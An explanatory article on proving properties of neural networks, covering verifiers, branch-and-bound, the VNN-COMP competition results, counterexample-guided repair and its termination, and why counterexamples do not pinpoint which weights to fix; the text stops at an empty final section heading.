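# Building neural networks that provably satisfy a stated property

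## What a verifier proves about a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function that a computer fits to examples. People use these functions to recognise images, predict when an aircraft part will wear out and decide which way a drone should turn to avoid a collision. Developers usually judge a network by its accuracy on a finite set of test inputs, which doesn't guarantee how it will behave on other inputs. Neural network verification is the branch of computer science that aims to prove mathematically that a network gives an acceptable output on every input in a stated range. Programs called verifiers search for these proofs. Building a network for which a proof exists is a separate and less settled problem.

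### Properties and counterexamples

The plainest kind of network, the feed-forward network, takes a list of numbers and returns another list of numbers. It works in layers. Each hidden layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of offsets called biases, and applies a fixed non-linear function to every resulting number. In a ReLU network that function is max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. With a single hidden layer the whole network is

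net(x) = W₂ · max(0, W₁x + b₁) + b₂

and deeper networks repeat the inner step. Each unit that computes one max(0, z) is a neuron. Training adjusts the weights and biases; once it stops, they are constants and the network is an ordinary function. Since max(0, z) consists of two straight pieces, the whole network is linear in pieces: its input space divides into regions, and within each region the output is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

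*A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) gives the standard definitions. A property consists of a set X of inputs and a set Y of allowed outputs. The network satisfies the property if it maps every input in X to an output in Y. A specification is a set of properties, and a network satisfies the specification if it satisfies all of them. A counterexample is an input in X whose output falls outside Y, and a single one refutes the property.

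A satisfaction function turns "allowed" and "forbidden" into a number. It assigns each output y a score f(y), and it has to meet one condition: the score is at least zero exactly when y lies in Y. Verification then becomes a minimisation problem:

f* = the smallest value of f(net(x)) over all x in X

The sign of f* determines whether the property holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in X. If f* is zero or more, no input in X leads to a forbidden output, so the property holds. If f* is negative, the input that attains it is the worst counterexample by this score.

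### Two properties in full

Local robustness is the most studied property in image classification. A classifier computes a score y_i for each class i and picks the class with the highest score. Let x₀ be an image with correct class c, and let ε be a small radius. The input set is a box centred on x₀, containing every image that differs from x₀ by at most ε in each pixel. A typical ε is 1/255, one brightness step in an ordinary digital image. The output set contains all score lists in which c has the highest score. A suitable satisfaction function is the smallest difference y_c − y_i over all other classes i, which is positive exactly when c has the highest score. Each property covers only the images close to one x₀, so robustness on a test set of 10,000 images amounts to 10,000 properties.

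The other standard example comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. It consists of 45 small networks, one for each class of encounter. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons and takes five measurements: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles that describe the geometry of the encounter, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It returns five scores, one for "clear of conflict" (keep the current course) and four for weak or strong turns to the left or right. The system advises the action with the lowest score.

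In 2017 Katz and colleagues wrote ten safety rules for these networks. The second of them, φ₂, covers an intruder that is far away and slow. Its input set is:

- distance to the intruder of at least 55,947.691 feet
- own speed of at least 1,145 feet per second
- intruder speed of at most 60 feet per second
- any values for the two angles

Each network accepts only a bounded range of measurements, which gives finite limits to the open-ended intervals. The rule requires that "clear of conflict" never has the highest of the five scores, which would make it the least advised action. The satisfaction function is the largest of the differences y_i − y₁ over the four turns, where y₁ is the score for "clear of conflict", so the rule holds if at least one turn scores as high as y₁ or higher. This is a weak requirement, yet Boetius and colleagues found that 34 of the 45 networks violate it.

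### Verifiers and falsifiers

A falsifier only searches for counterexamples, usually by projected gradient descent. The search starts at a point in the input set, takes a small step in the direction in which the satisfaction function falls fastest, moves back into the set if the step has left it, and repeats. This is fast, and any counterexample it finds is easy to check by running the network. Failing to find one is little evidence that the property holds. Boetius and colleagues ran such a search from ten random starting points on ACAS Xu networks known to violate φ₂, and it generally failed to find a counterexample.

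A verifier also tries to prove that no counterexample exists. Two terms describe how far one can rely on it. A method is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if it always ends, given enough time, in either a proof or a counterexample. Many useful verifiers are sound and incomplete: sometimes they answer "unknown". An unsound method is a different matter, since its "proved" may be wrong. SobolBox, an entrant in the field's annual competition, samples the input set, refines the most extreme outputs it finds, and reports that a property holds if none of them violates it. Its developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound", according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The competition's scoring reflects how much worse a wrong answer is than none: a correct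 result earns 10 points, an "unknown" earns nothing and an incorrect result costs 150. (Rounding errors and bugs can make even a method that is sound on paper return a false proof.)

### Relaxation and branch-and-bound

Finding f* exactly takes a lot of computation, but a proof only requires a lower bound on f* that is zero or more. A verifier finds such a bound by replacing the network with a relaxation, a simpler set that contains every value the network can take, and minimising over that set. The relaxation that takes the least computation keeps only a lower and an upper limit for each neuron, while the leading tools bound each neuron's curve with straight lines above and below it.

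A toy network with one input x and two hidden neurons illustrates the steps. Its output is max(0, x) − max(0, x − 0.5). The input ranges over [−1, 1], and the property requires an output of at most 0.6, so the satisfaction function is 0.6 minus the output. The property is true because the output is 0 for negative x, equals x between 0 and 0.5, and stays at 0.5 for larger x.

On [−1, 1], the first neuron, max(0, x), never rises above the line (x + 1)/2 that joins its two end points. Replacing the neuron with this line and keeping the second neuron as it is shows that the output is at most (x + 1)/2 − max(0, x − 0.5). This expression has a maximum of 0.75, at x = 0.5, so the satisfaction function is at least 0.6 − 0.75 = −0.15. This negative lower bound does not show whether the property holds, because the relaxation is too loose. The point x = 0.5 is not a counterexample, because the real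 network returns 0.5 there, which the property allows.

Splitting the problem into two cases fixes this. When x ≤ 0, the first neuron outputs exactly 0, the network returns 0, and the satisfaction function is 0.6. When x ≥ 0, the first neuron outputs exactly x, the network's output is at most 0.5, and the satisfaction function is at least 0.1. The satisfaction function is positive in both cases, and together they cover the whole input set, so the proof is complete.

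Branch-and-bound is this procedure on a large scale. The verifier computes a bound, stops if the bound proves the property, and otherwise splits on a neuron (or cuts the input box in two) and repeats this on each part. The search also ends if it finds a real counterexample in any part. For a ReLU network the procedure must finish, since after enough splits every neuron is either on or off, the network is linear in each part, and a standard solver can find the exact minimum. However, each neuron that can be both on and off within the input set may double the number of parts, so the 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network allow for up to 2³⁰⁰ cases.

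Better engineering cannot remove this worst case unless P = NP, which would be surprising. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, credit Katz and colleagues (2017) and Sälzer and Lange (2021) with showing that verification is NP-complete. Solutions to NP-complete problems are quick to check, but nobody knows an algorithm that solves any of these problems quickly in all cases. A fast algorithm for one would give a fast algorithm for all of them.

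Translating 3-SAT, the best-known NP-complete problem, into a verification problem shows why verification is hard. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to variables satisfies every clause in a list of three-part clauses. With true written as 1 and false as 0, the neuron max(0, b − a − c) outputs 1 when the clause "a or not b or c" fails and 0 otherwise. The network's first output is 1 minus the sum of all such neurons, so it reaches 1 exactly when every clause holds. A second output, built from two more neurons per variable, is positive whenever a variable is strictly between 0 and 1. The property to verify is that the network never produces a first output of at least 1 together with a second output of at most 0. A counterexample is a solution to the 3-SAT problem, so a verifier that was always fast would also solve 3-SAT fast. Networks of this kind,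 each with one hidden layer and at most 100 inputs, form one of the competition's benchmarks, and four tools solved all 100 instances. NP-completeness limits what one can promise for every network, but it does not determine how hard a given network is to verify.

### What current tools can handle

VNN-COMP, a competition for verifiers, gives the best available picture of what they can do. It runs all tools on hardware of equal cost. Each instance pairs one network with one property and has a time limit. In 2025, eight teams competed on 16 regular benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 edition had thirteen tools and 24 regular benchmarks with 3,373 instances. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound on a graphics processor. It settled 3,164 instances, 1,982 with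 a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample. A team at Stony Brook University came second with 3,108, using a verifier it had built in two months with an AI coding assistant.

The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on six of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues report.

| Networks | Parameters | Instances solved |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
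| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic-sign networks with binary weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 36 of 45, all by counterexample |

Verifiers have become much faster on the ACAS Xu benchmark. The original verification runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved every instance within a 116-second limit, and α,β-CROWN took about two seconds on many of them.

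A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the transformers, but some of its 18 properties let only a single pixel change, so the verifier has a much smaller set of inputs to cover. The transformers have only two or three layers, but every pixel may change by 1/255, and they contain more kinds of non-linear operation than a plain ReLU network. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances. That result may be unreliable, because the benchmark's designers had removed nearly all instances with counterexamples, so a false proof would probably go unnoticed, and the organisers penalised ten of ACT's answers on other benchmarks. At least for CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and the transformers, the shares in the table understate what the tools would achieve on randomly chosen images, because the designers left out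 the instances that a basic bounding method could already prove.

Proofs are much harder to find than counterexamples. One entrant, SuperSimple, is a deliberately basic baseline that runs projected gradient descent, then one round of linear bounds without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with the winner's 1,182, but only 544 proofs, compared with the winner's 1,982.

These results are still far from covering the largest AI systems. In the competition's one text benchmark, a language model turns sentences into vectors, and a classifier with 4,000 parameters sorts those vectors into two classes. The verifier checks only the classifier, so the proof doesn't cover the language model.

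### Obtaining a network that passes

Of the 186 ACAS Xu instances, 139 ended in a proof and 47 in a counterexample. Each counterexample gives the engineer an input on which the network breaks a rule, but it does not fix the network. A verifier only checks a finished network, so building one that passes requires a separate method.

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, placed this question within a wider programme. They listed five challenges for anyone who wants AI systems with proofs of correctness:

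1. Modelling the environment, when nobody can even list all the variables that matter in, say, rush-hour traffic.
2. Writing the specification, which is hard for tasks such as telling people from other objects.
3. Modelling a system that learns, with its many parameters and its capacity to change as new data arrive.
4. Building computational engines that can train, test and verify at the necessary scale.
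5. Designing systems that are correct by construction, so that verification is part of the design process from the start.

Seshia and colleagues called the fifth challenge, designing for verification, "perhaps the toughest challenge of all" because a full solution depends on solving the other four. The competition results show progress on the fourth, at least for networks of moderate size, but a faster verifier only helps a designer check candidates, not produce them. Seshia and colleagues saw no need to wait for the other challenges to be solved, and suggested that designing for verification might make them easier. In the most common approach they described, a program returns a counterexample to each of a learner's attempts, and the learner tries again.

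## Training on counterexamples, and why the loop may not end

This exchange between a learner and a checker is called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. It comes from program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs from a specification. A synthesiser keeps a list of test inputs and proposes a program that behaves correctly on all of them. A verifier then checks whether the program is correct on every possible input. If the program fails on some input, the synthesiser adds that input to its list and proposes another program.

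This loop has to end when the number of possible inputs is finite. For example, a program that takes two 8-bit numbers has 65,536 possible inputs. Each failing input is new, because the program already behaves correctly on everything in the list, so the loop eventually runs out of inputs. Boetius and colleagues point out that the results in program synthesis that guarantee termination only cover finite input sets. A neural network takes real numbers, and even a tiny box of them contains infinitely many points, so the loop could in principle find new counterexamples forever.

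### From a robot arm to a general algorithm

Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella brought the idea to neural networks in 2010. Their verifier used a relaxation of the network, so some of its counterexamples were spurious, meaning that the relaxation broke the rule at those inputs but the real network did not. They suspected that the real network was close to breaking the rule there too, and added these inputs to the training data. According to *Thoughts on "An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks"*, a blog post about their paper, this brought the network's outputs closer to the safe interval. The network predicted the position of a robot arm's tip from six joint angles. It had three hidden neurons and was trained on 141 examples, apparently in 0.64 seconds. The post also notes that the loop retrains the network repeatedly, which is hard to imagine for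 a network that takes days or weeks to train.

Later versions retrain on real counterexamples. Boetius and colleagues describe them all with one algorithm, which they trace to Goldberger and colleagues (2020). Let θ stand for all the weights and biases of the network, and let J(θ) measure how badly the network does its ordinary job. J can be the usual training loss, or the distance between the new weights and the original ones. The task is then to

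minimise J(θ) subject to f(net_θ(x)) ≥ 0 for every x in X

where f is the satisfaction function and X the property's input set. Each x contributes one constraint, so there are infinitely many. The algorithm replaces them with the finitely many it has found so far:

1. Find weights θ that minimise J while keeping f(net_θ(x)) ≥ 0 at each counterexample x found so far. In the first round there are none, so this is ordinary training.
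2. Run a verifier to find the input in X with the lowest value of f.
3. If that value is at least zero, stop. Otherwise add the input to the list of counterexamples and go back to step 1.

If the loop ends, the final weights satisfy every constraint and have the lowest J of any weights that do. This is because step 1 minimises J under only some of the constraints, and any weights that satisfy all the constraints also satisfy those, so they cannot have a lower J. If step 1 finds only a local minimum, the result is a local minimum of the full problem. However, step 1 may fail to remove the counterexamples, or the loop may never stop.

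### Two ways to remove a counterexample

The simplest way to carry out step 1 is to add the counterexample to the training data and train again. This requires a label, the correct output for that input. A property usually rules out some outputs but doesn't specify which of the others is correct. *Repairing Neural Networks for Safety in Robotic Systems using Predictive Models* (2024) lists the need for labels as a drawback because it may mean collecting more data.

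In some applications the label is easy to get. *Building Verified Neural Networks for Computer Systems with Ouroboros* (Wei, Jia and colleagues, 2023) trains a network as a database index, which predicts where a key sits in a sorted list. The true position of every key can be looked up in the database, so any counterexample can be labeled. *Deep Learning Meets Formal Methods* (Muraro, 2025) labels counterexamples for a collision-avoidance network with the allowed output closest to the network's wrong one. Suppose the network gives two actions the scores 0.6 and 0.4, and the property requires the second to score at least as high as the first. The closest allowed output is 0.5 for both, so that is the label. Staying close to the original output limits the damage to the network's accuracy on similar inputs. However, the label lies on the border of what the property allows, so a small training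 error in the wrong direction leaves the counterexample in place. Muraro adds ten slightly varied copies of each corrected point and checks that each one satisfies the property.

The other approach treats the property as a constraint and needs no label. Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues (2021), in *SpecRepair*, add a penalty to the training loss for each counterexample xᵢ:

J(θ) + Σ μᵢ · max(0, −f(net_θ(xᵢ)))

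If the network violates the property at xᵢ with a score of −0.3, the penalty is 0.3 times the weight μᵢ. Once the score reaches zero, the penalty disappears and training can go back to improving accuracy. The weights μᵢ start at 1, and SpecRepair updates them during training. Wei and colleagues use a penalty of the same form when they have no label. If an output must stay below 10 and the network returns 20, they add max(output − 10, 0) to the loss, which pushes the output down without specifying a target value.

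SpecRepair also saves search time by looking for counterexamples with a falsifier first and calling a verifier only when the falsifier finds nothing. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues report that one call to the verifier is typically enough. Boetius and colleagues tested the same arrangement with additional falsifiers and found that it often needed several more rounds with the verifier. SpecRepair stops after a fixed number of repair steps, so it always halts, but it may do so without producing a safe network.

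It isn't clear whether adding data or adding a penalty works better in general. When Wei and colleagues trained a database index both ways, adding data produced a verified network in 4 hours, while the penalty had not produced one after 24 hours. However, they applied the penalty to the verifier's bounds on the output, whereas SpecRepair applies it to individual counterexamples.

### When the loop must end

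Boetius and colleagues asked for which models the loop is certain to end, assuming that step 1 succeeds and that the verifier always returns the worst counterexample.

The loop ends for linear models. If the score f(net_θ(x)) is linear in x and the input set is a box, or any other bounded shape with flat sides, the lowest score always occurs at a corner. There are finitely many corners, and none can appear as a counterexample twice, because step 1 has already corrected the score there. This covers linear regression, linear support vector machines (a simple kind of classifier) and networks with no non-linear functions. A box with five inputs has 32 corners, so the loop ends after at most 32 counterexamples. A box around a 784-pixel image has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, so the theorem gives little indication of how long the loop will take.

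The same argument works for a single ReLU neuron. As one input rises and the others stay fixed, the neuron's output either never falls or never rises. Starting from a worst counterexample anywhere in the box, one can therefore move each input in turn to an end of its range without raising the score. This leads to a corner where the score is just as low. Linear classifiers built from a single sigmoid neuron, whose output varies smoothly between 0 and 1, behave the same way. The theorem requires the verifier to return a corner when several points tie for worst, and this is easy to arrange.

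This argument fails with as few as two neurons. The sum max(0, x − c) + max(0, c − x) is the distance between x and c, so its lowest point is at x = c, which may be anywhere inside the input set. Training can change c, because c is a bias. Each round can therefore move the worst counterexample to a point the loop has not checked, and there are infinitely many possible points.

If the input set is unbounded, the loop can run forever. An example from Boetius and colleagues has a single adjustable number θ and two outputs, max(0, −θ) and max(0, θ − x). The input x can be any real number, the outputs must add up to at least 1, and the quantity to minimize, J, is the first output. The best solution is θ = −1, which makes the first output 1 for every x, but the loop never reaches it. Suppose the loop starts at θ = 0, since J is 0 for any θ ≥ 0. Both outputs are then 0 for every x ≥ 0, so all these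 inputs are equally bad counterexamples. If the verifier returns x = 5, raising θ to 6 fixes that input and keeps J at 0, whereas moving θ to −1 would raise J to 1. Now every x ≥ 6 is a counterexample, so the loop raises θ again, and each round moves it further from −1.

This network has an unusual design. Boetius and colleagues also found a case where the loop never ends for a standard network, but there the loop adjusts only one parameter. In practice, input sets are nearly always bounded, including those for local robustness and the ACAS Xu rules, so counterexamples cannot grow without limit as they do here. For ordinary networks with bounded input sets, Boetius and colleagues could neither prove that the loop ends nor find a case where it doesn't.

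### An endless run in numbers

Most verifiers stop at the first counterexample they find. Boetius and colleagues call these early-exit verifiers, and they call a verifier that always returns the worst counterexample an optimal verifier. With an early-exit verifier, the loop can run forever even on a linear model with a bounded input set.

Their example is the model net(x) = θ − x, where x lies between 0 and 1. The output must be at least 0, and the cost J is the size of θ. Since x can be as large as 1, the correct answer is θ = 1. The loop starts at θ = 0, the cheapest value, and every x above 0 is a counterexample. Suppose the verifier returns x = 1/6. The cheapest θ that fixes this input is 1/6, which leaves every x above 1/6 as a counterexample. The verifier is then free to return 1/4, then 3/10, and so on:

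| Round | θ before | Counterexample returned | θ after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 3/10 | 3/10 |
| 4 | 3/10 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 98 | 0.4899 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

In round N the counterexample is 1/2 − 1/(N + 2). These values rise but never reach 1/2, so θ approaches 1/2 and never gets to 1, even though every answer from the verifier is correct and step 1 always finds the smallest fix. An optimal verifier would return x = 1 in the first round. θ would then be 1, and the next check would find no counterexample.

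This sequence arises only if the verifier returns a very unlucky series of counterexamples and each repair is as small as possible. Suppose instead that step 1 requires a margin, so the output at every known counterexample must be at least 0.01. Each new counterexample is larger than the current θ, and the next θ is at least 0.01 larger than that counterexample. After at most 100 counterexamples, θ has passed 1 and the loop ends, whichever counterexamples the verifier returns. The only drawback is that θ may end up as high as 1.01.

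A margin also ensures that the loop ends for ordinary networks, if the weights stay within fixed limits. Under these limits, the scores of two inputs differ by at most some constant L times the distance between them. After step 1, the score is at least the margin δ at every old counterexample and below zero at any new one, so the new one must lie more than δ/L from all the old ones. A bounded input set can contain only finitely many points with that spacing, so the loop eventually ends, either with a proof or because no weights within the limits meet all the constraints.

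The number of rounds may still be enormous. If each input ranges from 0 to 1, the spacing is 0.1, and the distance between two points is their largest difference in any one input, then there is room for at most 10ⁿ counterexamples with n inputs. That limit is 1,000 for three inputs and 10⁷⁸⁴ for a small image with 784 inputs. The argument also depends on step 1 always succeeding, which gradient-based training does not ensure.

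### What happened in experiments

Boetius and colleagues ran the loop with both kinds of verifier, using SpecRepair's penalties to remove the counterexamples. Three of their sets of repairs were:

- 50 repairs of a small network that recognises handwritten digits (from the MNIST dataset), each to make it robust around 25 training images with a radius of 0.03
- 34 repairs of ACAS Xu networks that violate φ₂
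- 100 repairs of a network with 20 hidden neurons that predicts whether two moving particles will collide, each to make it robust around ten inputs

Repair with the early-exit verifier succeeded in every MNIST and ACAS Xu case. Repair with the optimal verifier succeeded in 96% of the MNIST cases and 82.5% of the ACAS Xu cases, and reached the three-hour time limit in the others. On the collision-detection network, both succeeded in 90% of cases.

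The early-exit verifier was also usually faster on the larger networks. Boetius and colleagues show in their conference slides that it gave the quicker repair in 86% of the MNIST cases and 97% of the ACAS Xu cases. The optimal verifier often needed fewer rounds (in 56% and 79% of cases), as the theory suggests, but finding the worst counterexample took so long that the whole repair was rarely faster. On the collision-detection network, the two usually finished within 30 seconds of each other. Using projected gradient descent as a falsifier until it found no more counterexamples, then switching to the early-exit verifier, was the fastest method in 70% of the MNIST repairs.

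Repairs failed because time ran out or because training could not remove the counterexamples. The number of rounds never became unusually high, and none of the failures looked like an endless loop. Boetius and colleagues leave open why the loop ends in practice even with early-exit verifiers. They ran SpecRepair with a margin of 0.0001, which may be part of the explanation, though they describe no limit on the weights.

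The repaired networks mostly kept their accuracy. Median accuracy on MNIST was about 97.4%, compared with 97% for the original network, and the repaired ACAS Xu networks typically agreed with the originals on 99.6% of a large grid of inputs. However, one repaired ACAS Xu network satisfied φ₂ but picked the same action as the original on only 14.5% of the grid. A proof of φ₂ covers only inputs where the intruder is far away and slow, so it does not rule out such changes elsewhere. The MNIST proofs are also narrow, guaranteeing each repaired network's robustness around only 25 images. Boetius and colleagues acknowledge that specifications this small have no practical relevance, and chose them so that they could run many repairs.

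They also used their theory to build a better method for linear models. They tested it on a database index in which straight lines predict the position of an integer key in a sorted list of 190,000. Each property limits the prediction error over an interval of keys. Since the worst error on an interval occurs at one of its two ends, each property needs only two constraints instead of infinitely many, and a standard solver can find the best line without a loop. The table shows the share of 100 models that met the specification afterwards, for two limits on the error.

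| Method | Error of at most 100 positions | Error of at most 150 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Added training data (an early version of Ouroboros) | 30% | 77% |
| Penalties (SpecRepair) | 58% | 94% |
| Direct solution | 72% | 97% |

The direct method is exact, so it should fail only where no straight line meets the specification. At the tighter limit, the two loops therefore failed on many models that had a solution. Boetius and colleagues stopped Ouroboros after five rounds and SpecRepair after two, so endless looping did not cause these failures. In these tests, penalties worked better than added data. Wei and colleagues found the opposite, but they used a different kind of penalty.

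### Where the loop works

The later version of Ouroboros, which Wei and colleagues describe, is one of the clearest successes. They trained networks for five tasks inside computer systems and changed the plain loop in two ways. First, the verifier returns several counterexamples from different parts of the input set, and Ouroboros adds more training points around each one. Second, Ouroboros tests each new network on old counterexamples before the slow verification and immediately rejects any network that fails. The table gives the total time in seconds.

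| Network's job | Inputs | Ordinary training | Plain loop | Ouroboros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a key in a database | 1 | 34 | 47 | 47 |
| Predict how long a program will need a block of memory | 13 | 5 | 175 | 25 |
| Estimate how many rows a database query returns | 4 | 19 | 114 | 43 |
| Predict storage delays | 9 | 3 | 90 | 47 |
| Decide whether an item belongs to a set | 2 | 1 | over 600 | 474 |

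The last job has a weaker specification than the others, because it allows the network to be wrong on a small share of inputs. In the four jobs where Wei and colleagues compare accuracy, the verified networks came within two percentage points of the ordinary ones on normal test data, and did better in two. But a verified network isn't necessarily a good choice. In the set-membership job, it wrongly accepted 2.2% of items that were not in the set, compared with 56.2% for an unverified network of the same size. A conventional data structure wrongly accepted only 1% and used about a fifth of the memory that the verified network did.

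Two of the five specifications require monotonicity, meaning that the output must never fall when a particular input rises. For example, a database query that covers more rows should never get a smaller estimate. A counterexample is a pair of inputs, because the rule compares two inputs. Wei and colleagues prove that the output can't fall by bounding the network's slope and showing that it is never negative. Sivaraman and colleagues (2020) also used counterexamples to train monotonic networks.

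Muraro applied the loop to 40 networks from HorizontalCAS, an open-source system similar to ACAS Xu whose only inputs are the distance to the intruder and two angles. After each counterexample, he retrained the network for one pass through the data and verified it again, which took a few seconds. One rule requires a strong right turn when an intruder is close and approaching from the left. All 40 networks met it after an average of 11.1 rounds. Another rule requires a strong left turn near an intruder even if the previous advice was a weak right turn. This rule conflicts with the training data, but the loop still succeeded after an average of 44.4 rounds. In both cases, the average loss of accuracy was about 0.02 percentage points or less.

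Control engineers use the loop to train a controller together with a proof that it is stable. The proof is a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state of the system a number that is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and falls as the controlled system moves. If these conditions hold throughout a region, a system that starts close enough to the target will settle there. In neural Lyapunov control, this function is a neural network trained along with the controller. A counterexample is a state at which one of the conditions fails. It needs no label, because the training score is computed from the conditions. The method suits systems with few variables, such as a pendulum, whose state is an angle and a speed.

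The networks in these cases are small and have between one and 13 inputs, so a verifier can cover the whole input set quickly and there is limited room for new counterexamples. The MNIST repairs are the exception, with 784 inputs, but the boxes were small and each repair covered only a few images. Each counterexample also comes with a label or score that training can use. The specification mostly agrees with the training data, and Muraro's second rule shows how much slower the loop becomes when it does not.

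When a controller acts over time, correcting the last action before a violation may not help. A car may hit an obstacle because it was already going too fast several seconds earlier. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) search backwards from the violation for the latest point at which a different action would have kept the system safe. They also prove that their procedure ends, although it may end by reporting that it found no repair. The proof works by making the problem finite again. It covers a fixed number of time steps, and the controllers divide the possible states into finitely many cells, each with a single action that can be changed without affecting the other cells.

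Kresse and colleagues observe that repairing an ordinary network by fine-tuning is not guaranteed to end, or even to make progress. Retraining changes the network everywhere, so removing one counterexample can create others. An engineer also cannot tell from a counterexample which of the network's thousands of weights to change.

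## Why a counterexample does not show what to change

The usual explanation is that neural networks are opaque. Boetius and colleagues give this as the reason why engineers need automated repair. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *ART*, complain that when a proof fails, verifiers provide "no insight" into how to use the counterexamples to repair the network. The word "opaque" can refer to three separate problems:

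- Nobody can locate the computation that produced the wrong output.
- The network has no parts with their own contracts, so nobody can prove the parts correct one at a time. A contract states what a part may assume about its inputs and what it must guarantee about its outputs.
- Nobody can write the property down. No known formula over pixel values means "this image contains a pedestrian", so the verifier has no input set to search.

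A network can have one of these problems without the others. For example, the ACAS Xu rules are easy to write down, but engineers still can't tell which weights cause a network to violate them.

### How programmers trace a bug

Suppose a program sets ticket prices and has separate lines of code for children, adults and pensioners. A programmer runs ten tests, and the two with pensioners fail. Automated fault localisation, as *FairFLRep* (2025) describes it, treats a statement as suspicious if many failing tests and few passing tests run it. Both failing tests run the line for pensioners, and no passing test does. The programmer reads that line, sees that it takes off 3% instead of 30%, and corrects it. Children's and adults' prices stay the same because the program never runs that line for them.

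Every input goes through every layer of a network, so inputs that satisfy the property and inputs that violate it use largely the same weights. They differ mainly in which ReLU neurons they activate. *DeepFault* (2019) ranks neurons by how strongly they are suspected of causing errors, using formulas from software testing. Slightly changing a correctly classified image to make the top-ranked neurons more active could cause a misclassification, which is some evidence that these neurons contribute to errors. However, the ranking does not determine what value any weight should have.

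A weight may have no correct value. Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019), in *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, question whether a network can contain a fault in the programmer's sense. People put bugs into code by mistake, whereas a network's errors emerge from training, and nobody intended any weight to have a particular value.

### More features than neurons

A feature is something in the input that a network detects, such as a wheel or a face. Networks often spread a feature over many neurons, and each neuron contributes to many features, so an engineer often can't find a single neuron for pedestrians and adjust it. In what interpretability researchers call superposition, a layer represents more features than it has neurons, which forces the features to overlap.

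A toy network shows how this works. Its inputs p, c and s are 1 if a pedestrian, a cyclist or a road sign is present, and 0 otherwise. It has only two hidden neurons, which apply no ReLU:

h₁ = p − 0.5c − 0.5s
h₂ = 0.87c − 0.87s

Three outputs recover the features:

pedestrian = max(0, h₁)
cyclist = max(0, −0.5h₁ + 0.87h₂)
sign = max(0, −0.5h₁ − 0.87h₂)

If only one feature is present, its output is 1 and the others are 0. If a pedestrian and a cyclist appear together, each output is only 0.5. Training does little to correct this if the two rarely appear together, but a verifier also checks rare combinations.

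Suppose the property requires a pedestrian output of at least 0.8 whenever a pedestrian is present. The input with both a pedestrian and a cyclist is then a counterexample. The cyclist lowers h₁ by 0.5, so an obvious fix is to set that weight to zero. The table shows the pedestrian, cyclist and sign outputs before and after the fix.

| Present | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
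| Cyclist | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0.75, 0 |
| Pedestrian and cyclist | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1, 0.25, 0 |
| Cyclist and sign | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.25, 0.25 |
| Pedestrian and sign | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.5, 0, 0.5 |

The fix removes the counterexample, but the network still violates the property when a pedestrian and a sign appear together. The fix also halves the sign output when a cyclist and a sign appear together, although that scene contains no pedestrian.

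### The argument and its weak points

The case that a counterexample cannot guide a repair has four steps:

1. A counterexample consists of one input and the output that the network gives for it.
2. A targeted fix requires knowing what caused that output.
3. The cause is spread over weights that the network also uses for other inputs.
4. Therefore nobody can predict what else a fix will change, and repair becomes a search through possible weights instead of a diagnosis.

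The first step is true but incomplete. An engineer who has the network can also compute every intermediate value and the gradient, which measures how much a tiny change in each weight would change the output. This seems to offer a way to find the weights that cause the error.

Lin and colleagues use a small network that decides whether a car should report or ignore an object, given its approach speed v and angle θ. The hidden neurons are q₁ = max(0, v + 0.5θ) and q₂ = max(0, v − θ). The score for "report" is q₁ − q₂, and the score for "ignore" is 0.5q₁ + q₂. The property requires "report" to score higher whenever v is between 0 and 5 and θ is between 0.5 and 2.5. The input v = 4, θ = 1 is a counterexample, because "report" scores 1.5 and "ignore" scores 5.25.

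The table gives the gradient of the difference between the two scores, "report" minus "ignore", at this counterexample.

| Weight | Value | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| v to q₁ | 1 | 2 |
| θ to q₁ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| v to q₂ | 1 | −8 |
| θ to q₂ | −1 | −2 |
| q₁ to "report" | 1 | 4.5 |
| q₂ to "report" | −1 | 3 |
| q₁ to "ignore" | 0.5 | −4.5 |
| q₂ to "ignore" | 1 | −3 |

Changing any of the eight weights would help. For example, lowering the weight from v to q₂ to 0.5 removes the counterexample, and so does raising the weight from q₁ to "report" to 2. The two resulting networks give different outputs at v = 5, θ = 1, where the first still ignores the object and the second reports it. Both ignore an object at v = 5, θ = 0.5, so neither satisfies the property.

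The gradient at a counterexample correctly describes the effect of changing the weights, but only for tiny changes and only on that input. It does not identify which weight is "wrong". It is also zero for the incoming weights of any ReLU neuron that is off at the counterexample, even if the network fails because that neuron should be on.

### How far anyone can locate the cause

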